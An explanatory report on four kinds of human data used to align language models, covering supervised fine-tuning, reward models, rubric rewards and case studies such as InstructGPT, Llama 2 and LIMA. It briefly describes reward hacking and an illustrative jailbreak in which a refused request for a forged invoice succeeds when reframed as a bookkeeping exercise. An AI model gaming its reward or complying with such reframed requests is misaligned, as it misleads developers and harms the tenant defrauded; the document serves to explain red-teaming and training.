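# Four kinds of human data for aligning language models: demonstrations, preference rankings, adversarial prompts and rubric scores

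## How human data enters the training of a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. During post-training, they shape how the model answers people, partly with data produced by annotators, who are paid workers or volunteers. Annotators may write answers for the model to imitate (demonstrations) or rank several answers to the same prompt (preference rankings). They also write prompts meant to make the model break its rules or fail (adversarial prompts) and grade answers against a written list of criteria called a rubric (rubric scores).

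A developer often buys several of these kinds of data from the same suppliers. In *Decoding Alignment*, an audit of the public documents on six model families, Chalkidis (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic on the work it sends to "data work platforms", where people choose preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria and test models adversarially. Whether a single annotation product could supply every kind of data depends largely on what each kind does once it reaches the model.

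### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting plausible text, which is a different objective from following instructions. If a tenant asks a freshly pretrained model whether the landlord may keep the deposit, the model may answer, or it may just as well continue with a second tenant's question, because web pages often run that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, was asked in French for a short story about a frog and produced three more requests for stories.

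To make a pretrained model answer questions instead of extending them, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. They show the model prompts paired with answers that people wrote, and train it to reproduce those answers word by word. After enough examples, the model also answers questions that no annotator saw.

Developers use preference rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a response. The reward model gives each response a single score, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Developers need this model because the next step requires far more judgments than they could pay people to make.

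That next step is reinforcement learning. The main model generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. People do not look at these responses one by one. In the usual formulation, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier copy, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without it, the model can find odd responses that score well although no reader would like them, a failure known as reward hacking.

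Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) explains that direct preference optimisation trains the main model on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods use the same human preference data.

Rubric scores enter where the reward model's score does. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum over the criteria:

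$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $c_k$ is one criterion, $s$ is the mark the response gets on it, and $w_k$ is the number of points the criterion is worth. Developers add adversarial prompts to the pool used in the other steps, rather than giving them a separate step, and also use them to test a model before release.

### One question, four records

For a demonstration, an annotator writes an answer to the tenant's question. The answer says that the landlord can usually deduct unpaid rent and damage beyond ordinary wear from the deposit, but that the rules depend on where the tenant lives, and that the tenant should ask in writing for an itemised list of deductions. The record contains the prompt and the answer, but no worse answer for comparison and no explanation of why this one is good.

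For a preference ranking, the model writes the answers and an annotator ranks them. For example, it might produce four answers to a question about a rental deposit. Answer A claims that a landlord may always keep the deposit, B is correct but buried in six paragraphs, C is correct and asks where the tenant lives, and D only recommends a lawyer. The annotator ranks them C, B, D, A, from best to worst. The record consists of the prompt, the four answers and their order, from which a developer can extract six pairwise comparisons. It shows that the annotator preferred C to the others, but not whether C is a good answer. It includes the annotator's reason for placing D above A only if the software collects it.

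An annotator who is trying to make the model fail might pose as the landlord instead of the tenant. The annotator first asks for a fake carpet-cleaning invoice to justify keeping the deposit, and the model refuses. The annotator then asks for "a realistic sample invoice" for a bookkeeping course, with the tenant's address and last month's date, and the model complies. This record contains the failure the annotator was trying to cause, the whole conversation and the outcome. The whole conversation is needed because the last message looks harmless on its own.

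For a rubric score, someone who knows tenancy law first writes criteria for this question. An answer earns three points for saying that the rules vary by place, three for separating damage from ordinary wear, and two for telling the tenant to request an itemised list. It loses four for inventing a legal deadline. A response that meets the first two criteria, omits the list and invents a deadline scores 3 + 3 + 0 − 4 = 2 out of a possible 8. The record contains the prompt, the answer, the criteria and the mark on each, so a developer can see which faults lowered the score. This method takes preparation, since nobody can mark an answer until the criteria exist.

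Rankings and rubric marks are tied to a particular model because they are judgments of text that it produced. If the next version no longer makes the mistakes found in a low-ranked answer, that ranking is of little use in training it. Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning judgments of responses from the model being trained or a close relative. With other data, according to Song, training concentrates on responses that the model is unlikely to generate. Demonstrations do not depend on a model's output, though they may read quite unlike anything the model would write.

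### InstructGPT, the 2022 case

InstructGPT, the model family that Ouyang and colleagues built, is still among the best documented examples of the whole sequence. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors had to write the earliest prompts, because hardly anyone sent instructions to a model that could not yet follow them.

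| Training set | Prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | an order over 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | none | 31,144 | nothing |

The first count, about 13,000, overstates how much people wrote, because OpenAI made several training examples from a single contractor's instruction by varying the worked examples attached to it. The second, about 33,000, understates the number of judgments, because ranking four answers produces 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36. The third set's prompts, about 31,000, are real but have no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

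OpenAI also used the datasets in combination. It chose the final supervised model by its reward model score, and it shifted the reward scale so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Most of the answers that the contractors ranked came from models trained on the demonstrations, so weak demonstrations would have affected the rankings too. A smaller share came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

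OpenAI was already using something close to rubric scoring in 2022. Its contractors gave each output a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The questions were the same for every prompt, whereas a modern rubric often has criteria written for a single prompt. OpenAI used these marks to evaluate the finished models, and Chalkidis found no sign in the paper that it also trained on them.

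Adversarial prompts were the kind of data missing from InstructGPT's training. Ouyang and colleagues left them to future work, suggesting that labelers could look for the model's worst behaviour and that the results could then be "labeled and added to the dataset". Two weaknesses of InstructGPT suggest how this gap affected it. The models sometimes accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises and thought that adversarial collection could help a great deal. The models also obeyed harmful instructions in most cases. Missing data only partly explains this, because OpenAI had also told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data.

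The human data had a large effect for its size. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Supervised fine-tuning produced part of the gain, and reinforcement learning on the rankings added more. Together, they used less than 2 percent as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

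### What has changed since

Collection grew quickly. By 2023 Meta had gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models, according to the documents that Chalkidis examined. A more recent figure emerged when Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safety filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they generated around 133 million exchanges. An exchange is not a finished training record, so this number is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts. The workforce figures, 40 people for InstructGPT and tens of thousands for Anthropic, are easier to compare.

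Model-generated data grew as well. Meta's report on Llama 3, which Chalkidis quotes, states that "most of our training data is model-generated". Models now write many of the answers that annotators once wrote, and LLM judges compare and grade responses in place of people. Song attributes the shift to the cost and variability of human judgment, and also lists its side effects, including a tendency of LLM judges to favour longer answers and answers from related models. Anthropic's lists of its annotators' tasks are consistent with this shift. The system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, in a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues platforms' policy clauses, names "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but not writing demonstrations. The list may be incomplete, but one would expect models to take over demonstrations first, since they are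 built to produce text.

The other large change is the use of rubrics. Shan and Shao start their history of rubrics in 2022 with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model critique and compare responses under a fixed set of written principles. They treat such a constitution as a more general form of a rubric for a single prompt. Fifteen of the 19 methods they classify have citations dated 2026.

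In much of this work, a person writes or checks the criteria and a model scores the responses. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes/no criteria each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses of a small model in training. Responses with a perfect score rose from 21 of 81 to 30 of 81. The average training score rose for three passes through the data, then fell during the fourth and fifth. The roughly 3,000 criteria were enough to supply a reward for every response the small model generated. A ranking applies only to the answers the annotator saw, so scoring new ones requires a reward model.

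Developers do not disclose how much human data of each kind goes into current frontier models. Chalkidis found that newer documents give far less detail than those of 2022 and 2023. In its October model report, Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, possibly with user feedback, but gives no quantities. Outsiders can therefore check little of the evidence for claims that human data has become marginal or that it matters more than ever.

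### Why four kinds

Dividing human data into four kinds is convenient, but other divisions are just as defensible. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. Three concern the person giving it: what the feedback is meant to do, whether it is explicit, and whether the person volunteers it or responds to a request. Three describe what the feedback is about: whether it covers one behaviour or compares several, whether it addresses a whole response or some feature of it, and whether the model produced the behaviour or the person imagined it. The last three matter mainly for the reward model: how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback spans, how many options the person had, and whether other signals accompany it.

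Demonstrations and rankings are far apart on this map. A demonstration is a standalone instruction that describes behaviour the model has not shown, and it can be any of a practically unlimited set of texts. A ranking evaluates responses the model actually gave by comparing them, and the number of possible orders is finite. Rubric scoring involves two tasks: writing the criteria, which resembles what Metz and colleagues call descriptive feedback because it deals with features and rules, and marking an answer, which is ordinary evaluation of a single response. One could fairly count these as two kinds of data, particularly now that a person often writes the criteria and a model marks the answers.

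*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), another survey, divides feedback more coarsely, by the form of the signal, into ordinal (an order), cardinal (a score) and linguistic (words). It puts demonstrations and edits in one class and groups rubric ratings with plain star ratings.

Both schemes have room for feedback that the four kinds leave out or cover only loosely:

- Edits change part of a model's answer. For Llama 3, annotators could edit the response they had chosen, which gave Meta an order of edited over chosen over rejected and a corrected text at the same time.
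- Thumbs-up votes are yes/no judgments that users volunteer. Metz and colleagues warn that developers should consider how often a user votes at all, since people tend to bother only when an answer is very good or very bad.
- Marked passages attach a judgment to a sentence or a few words, for instance to the invented deadline in the tenant's answer.
- Written critiques comment on an answer ("the argument lacks evidence") and leave the rewriting to someone else.

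This report counts four kinds of human data for a practical reason. People produce something different for each (a finished text, a ranking, a successful attack or a set of scores), and a project manager has to recruit, instruct and check them differently. Most other forms are added to one of the four as an extra field or step.

Adversarial prompts have the weakest claim to be counted among the four kinds of data, and neither survey's scheme includes them. Metz and colleagues define feedback as something that assigns a value to a behaviour, whereas an adversarial prompt reveals a behaviour without assigning it a value. A developer learns from the landlord's bookkeeping prompt that the model will forge an invoice, but the prompt cannot teach the model what to do instead until someone writes a proper refusal, ranks a refusal above the forgery, or marks both against a rubric. Chalkidis recounts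 that Anthropic combined prompting and ranking in its early work on harmlessness. Crowdworkers tried to draw harmful responses from a model and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two. Their choices went into the training data as comparisons.

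## Demonstrations: a person writes the answer

Demonstrations are the closest of the four kinds of data to ordinary professional writing. The annotator receives a question, finds the answer and writes it in a house style, and an editor approves it or sends it back.

### From prompt to accepted answer

The annotator first needs a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write the earliest prompts for InstructGPT. They asked for any task the contractors could think of, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on the uses customers had described when joining the waiting list. Once customers' prompts arrived, contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts when the task was very unclear.

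Annotators then research the answer, a stage IBM has described in unusual detail. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators for about a year from May 2024 as they built conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. The annotator asks a question, and the system finds at least three passages and drafts an answer. The annotator marks each passage as relevant or irrelevant, searches for passages the system missed, and has it draft again. The annotator then edits the draft until it is complete, concise and faithful to the passages, and asks the next question. Annotators can't change earlier questions, because later ones depend on them. IBM wanted these conversations mainly for testing models, but writing training data involves the same work.

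Writing demonstrations is slow. IBM's seven in-house annotators estimated that they took 60 to 75 minutes to create a conversation and another 30 to 45 to review one. An outside vendor supplied 40 more annotators, and the 24 of them who answered IBM's survey estimated an average of 30 to 45 minutes per conversation.

The writers follow a style guide. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second Llama model family, Meta told its annotators to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put being harmless ahead of being informative when the two conflicted. OpenAI gave its contractors detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

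At Meta, a team of content managers then reviewed the answers by hand. They approved an answer if it fitted the conversation so far, followed the prompt, contained no writing errors and broke no safety rule. They corrected small faults themselves. If an answer needed major changes, they rejected it and gave the annotator written feedback. Someone has to read the answers because two good answers rarely share the same wording, so reviewers can't compute an agreement rate.

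A lot of work fails review. In the IBM project, the vendor's own quality team rejected 309 of 800 conversations. IBM's in-house annotators then accepted 69 percent of a sample of the rest, so only about four in ten of the vendor's conversations would have passed both checks. The in-house annotators accepted 87 percent of their own group's conversations, which were also longer and drew on more than twice as many different passages. Rosenthal and colleagues credit direct contact, because in-house annotators could message the researchers and get a personal reply, while vendor staff got feedback in batches through an intermediary. However, the in-house group was also more experienced, earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per accepted conversation, and reviewed both groups' work, so the study cannot separate the effect of direct contact from these other differences.

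### What the model learns from the text

Supervised fine-tuning breaks the accepted answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the annotator's answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training reduces the sum by making each of the annotator's tokens more likely, which makes the alternatives less likely.

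The sum covers only the answer. The model still reads the prompt but is not trained to predict it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka illustrates the reason with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 50. If the sum included both, about 95 percent of its terms would train the model to reproduce the user's words.

With longer conversations, developers can train on the last answer alone or on every answer, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter describes. If they train on every answer, a careless reply in the middle of a conversation does as much harm as one at the end.

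The formula has no term for truth or quality. Suppose an annotator, without checking, wrongly tells the tenant that the landlord must return the deposit within 14 days. Training then makes "14" more likely at that point and every other number less likely, including the right one. It also reinforces any spelling mistakes, needless apologies or padded openings in the annotator's answer.

Pooling many writers does not cancel out their faults, either. Training moves the model's probabilities towards how often the writers did each thing, so if five writers in a hundred open with flattery, a perfectly trained model will do so five times in a hundred. Lambert gives the mathematical reason in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training. This kind of training minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance that grows without limit as the model's probability for something in the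 data approaches zero. The model therefore has to give some probability to everything in the data. Meta's researchers describe the same effect in *Llama 2*. Even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and the model learned this variety, including the worst answers. They add that the best writers' ability limits what the model can learn this way.

Later training can repair some of the damage, since a reward model can learn to give the worst answers low scores. The loss is also a poor guide to the finished model's quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes through the data. They found that its loss on unseen demonstrations started to rise after the first pass, but people preferred its answers after more passes.

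Demonstrations, however well written, also do not fully prepare a model to continue its own text. During training, the model predicts each token from preceding text that a person wrote, but in use it continues from text it generated itself. After an early mistake, it may face a situation that no annotator demonstrated, and further errors become more likely. Lambert discusses this problem for models that learn from a stronger model's answers, but it applies equally to answers written by people, who normally correct their mistakes before submitting.

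### What the writer needs to be good at

The work calls for subject knowledge, clear writing and the ability to keep to one voice that many other people are also using. Meta's entry tests for annotators concentrated on the last two:

- A timed test of 50 minutes covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90 percent on the first part before they could continue.
- A test of 42 questions covered sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two of them. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written examples.
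- A test of 31 questions asked candidates to grade and rank answers. They had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26.
- A final exercise asked candidates to answer at least 6 of 18 prompts. They passed with an average mark above 4.

None of the four tested knowledge of a specialist subject. That made sense for a general chatbot in 2023, when a careful generalist could often write a better answer than the model. Skipping such a test would be a poor way to choose someone to write demonstrations about tenancy law for a current model.

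For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote some of the training answers themselves and tried to keep a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, this consistent format generally improved the model. They also made the answers they took from the web more consistent. They dropped answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that were very short, very long or in the first person, and they changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer".

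### Fewer and better: the 2023 experiments

*LIMA* tested how few demonstrations a model needs. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They assembled 1,000: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and 200 that they wrote themselves. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa on this set, without rankings or reinforcement learning.

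Crowd workers compared the resulting model with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 43 percent of the time. The figure was 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The model also did better than the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

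In separate tests on a smaller model, the researchers varied one property of the data at a time. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness score, as graded by ChatGPT, by half a point on a six-point scale. Diverse prompts also helped, but adding more examples without more variety helped little.

These results support careful selection more strongly than they support paying people to write, because only a fifth of the answers were written for the project. The 43 percent includes ties, so GPT-4 won in the other 57 percent of cases. The thousand examples also included only 13 demonstrations of refusing a harmful request, and the model responded safely to just 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts and 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

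Meta reached a similar conclusion with a larger budget. For Llama 2, it set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets and used fewer, better ones from its own vendors. Meta reported a notable improvement but gave no figure. It stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. The researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good, so they moved annotators to preference rankings. They also noticed that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models.

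A year later, Meta no longer required people to write its most carefully chosen examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a small training set for the part of Llama 3 that reads images. Either people or Meta's best models rewrote and verified every sample in it. Training on this set significantly improved the model's scores from human evaluators.

Developers still emphasize quality, but they now use larger datasets. The RLHF Book says a good general dataset has around a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that, and reserves small datasets for narrow purposes such as teaching a chat style. *LIMA* showed that a model can learn an assistant's manner from very few examples, but teaching it difficult mathematics or programming takes many more.

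### What carries over to new situations

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to use what it already knows, demonstrations should be a poor way to teach new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2 with short factual questions. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They sorted the other facts by how reliably the model got them right, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

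The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned the unknown facts, it got worse at questions it had previously answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to new questions, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes through the training data.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best stop | All questions, 50 passes | Questions the model always got right before, best stop | Same questions, 50 passes |
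|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The damage grew in a nearly straight line. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. A model that has learned a set made up entirely of known facts should score about 44, and one that has learned a set of unknown facts about 29. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because at that point the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing them from the data worked as well.

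In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, to control which facts the model had learned. They used some of these biographies in additional pretraining and held back others. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as degree subject, were about people whose biographies had been held back, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the test covered only people from the pretraining biographies. Accuracy on other attributes and on real-world facts also fell.

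Even a few examples did harm if every fact of that type was new. The researchers traced the errors to a drop in the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors.

Both experiments used short questions with one right answer, so they may overstate the risk for a long explanation in which the model has already learned most of the facts. The risk still matters to anyone hiring specialists, who are valuable partly because they can supply facts the model hasn't learned. One sensible response is to put the new facts in the prompt, as source documents, and have the specialist demonstrate how to use them. IBM's annotators worked roughly this way.

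In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on several kinds of material and tested whether they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas brought its own misbehaviour on the test close to zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

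Anthropic's study suggests that a model can learn more from an example that works through the reasons for a choice than from one that only shows the right choice in a familiar setting. For an annotator, that would mean explaining to the tenant why the law separates damage from ordinary wear, as well as stating that it does. However, the study's training data were not simply human-written, so it does not show that people should write such examples.

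### Where people still write better answers

People no longer write the answers for most prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers work up to 2026, Lambert concludes that model-written answers have "largely won" in supervised fine-tuning. Stronger models now produce better answers than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Another reason is the volume of text that models can produce. OpenThoughts 3, a model-written reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 tokens per prompt. *LIMA*'s entire training set had about 750,000 tokens.

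This is an expert's judgement. Direct comparisons are scarcer, but the IBM study contains one. Its reviewers accepted 72 percent of a small sample of 75 model-generated conversations. They accepted 69 percent of conversations from the vendor's annotators, who were hurried and had little direct contact with the researchers, and 87 percent from in-house staff, who were experienced, had an hour per conversation and could ask someone questions. The generated conversations drew on far fewer passages than the in-house ones, an average of 4.6 compared with 17.1, and tended to get worse as they got longer.

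Human writers still have an advantage when the task is long, when the answer depends on evidence that someone has to find and check, or when no existing model can produce a good answer to copy. According to Lambert, what developers buy has changed to match, and besides preference data they now mostly pay people to write prompts or work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Written demonstrations are also easier to schedule than rankings because they do not depend on the current model's output.

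### Work products and recorded computer use

A demonstration may be a finished piece of professional work rather than a chat reply. For GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn their real work into tasks. Each task came with an expert's finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. Other experts from the same occupation then compared that product with a model's, without knowing which was which.

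OpenAI built GDPval to evaluate models, so its work products serve as reference answers rather than training text. Making them still requires a realistic brief, an expert and several rounds of review, just as a demonstration does. The human lead has shrunk quickly. When GDPval appeared, experts judged the best model's work to be as good as the professional's or better in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2.

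For agents that operate a computer, the demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task. In *OpenCUA* (2025), Wang and colleagues describe software that runs in the background and records an annotator's screen, mouse and keyboard. They collected about 22,600 tasks across three operating systems and more than 200 applications and websites. They then condensed the stream of mouse movements and key presses into a short list of actions, each paired with a screenshot from just before it.

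Training works as it does for text, except that the model imitates actions instead of sentences. It also learns to imitate mistakes, such as a stray click, unless someone removes them, which is a weakness of text demonstrations too. Recordings also don't show why the person took each action. To deal with both problems, Wang and colleagues had a language model check the steps for mistakes and write out the reasoning behind them, so the finished demonstration combines a person's actions with a model's explanation.

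### When the annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer

Annotators paid per accepted item can earn more by using a chatbot, which produces a fluent answer in seconds. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West measured this in 2023 by asking workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study the same year, the rate was about 30 percent when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

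In a later study, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 percent of participants on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. None of these studies covered specialists writing demonstrations, who earn more per item and have more to lose. Chatbots have also improved a great deal since 2023, so they are more tempting to use and their text is harder to spot.

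Developers now train on model-written answers by choice, but when they generate the answers themselves, they know which model wrote them and can filter them accordingly. Lambert's lecture attributes model collapse, the gradual loss of variety when models train on their own output, mainly to unfiltered text from a single model, and recommends mixing in human data as one remedy. Pasted answers undermine that remedy because the developer counts them as human. They also defeat the purpose of hiring a person. If a developer pays a tenancy lawyer because current models get deposit law wrong, a pasted answer is likely to contain the same error, and fine-tuning will teach the model to repeat it.

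Banning all help from models would be unrealistic, and IBM's annotators started from a model's draft by design. The software kept the original draft next to the edited version, so reviewers could see what the person had changed. When an annotator pastes in an answer, reviewers have no such record unless the developer tracks how the annotator wrote it.

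## Preference rankings: a person compares answers

People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could not have written either one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert gives this as a core reason comparisons work so well. Comparisons also suit requests that have no right answer. For example, a reader can easily prefer one of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

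Choosing between two answers can still take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. A single choice took about seven minutes (419 seconds) on average. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, they needed only 36 seconds more, probably because reading and weighing the answers took most of the time.

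### What goes into the record

For Llama 2, each annotator wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model answered it. The annotator had to choose one answer and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. According to the *Llama 2* paper, Meta collected pairs instead of longer rankings because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. But OpenAI's longer rankings for InstructGPT produced comparisons faster. In conversations with several turns, annotators may choose an answer at every turn, and the conversation usually continues from the one they preferred.

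Scales differ in how many steps they have and whether they allow a tie. Anthropic's early work used eight steps with no middle option, so annotators had to lean towards one answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA that used six steps. Its annotators could also reject both answers, and they justified each choice in a sentence or two.

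Developers often discard some of the preference data they collect. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's researchers saying they left out ties and the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta did something similar for Llama 3.

| Collection | Scale | What the developer trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Eight steps, no tie | Direction only, without the weakest preferences |
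| Llama 2 | Four strengths | Direction and strength |
| Llama 3 | Four strengths | Pairs at the two strongest levels |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Six steps, or "neither is valid" | Direction and strength, averaged over three annotators |

A preferred answer may still be bad. Meta's annotators added a safety label to the comparisons they made for safety training. Both answers were unsafe in 35 percent of these pairs, both were safe in 47 percent, and only the preferred answer was safe in the other 18 percent. A reward model can still learn from two bad answers if one is less bad, but the preferred answer needs checking before anyone reuses it as a demonstration. NVIDIA's option to reject both answers catches some cases where both are bad.

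### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength $s$ and assumes that an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Rewards are easier to work with if they can take any value, including negative ones, so the next step is to write each strength as $s = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

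$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the odds are $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the answer with the higher reward wins 73 percent of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

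The predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to the tenant's question would not change them. Comparisons therefore cannot show how good an answer is in absolute terms. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing which model is best under the usual training objective. OpenAI shifted its rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, which was a convenient level that the comparisons did not determine.

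The model also makes the strong assumption that one number per answer explains people's choices. If 73 percent prefer C to B and 73 percent prefer B to D, the two reward gaps of 1 add up to 2, so 88 percent should prefer C to D. But Lambert points out that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, and can be circular when the choice is complex. No set of rewards can represent circular preferences. And if half the annotators want a short answer and half want a thorough one, the two answers end up with similar rewards, as if everyone were indifferent.

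### Training the reward model on a whole ranking

Developers usually make a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model. For a ranking of $K$ answers, Ouyang and colleagues trained it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator ranked higher, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. The tenancy ranking of C, B, D, A contains six pairs: C over B, C over D, C over A, B over D, B over A and D over A.

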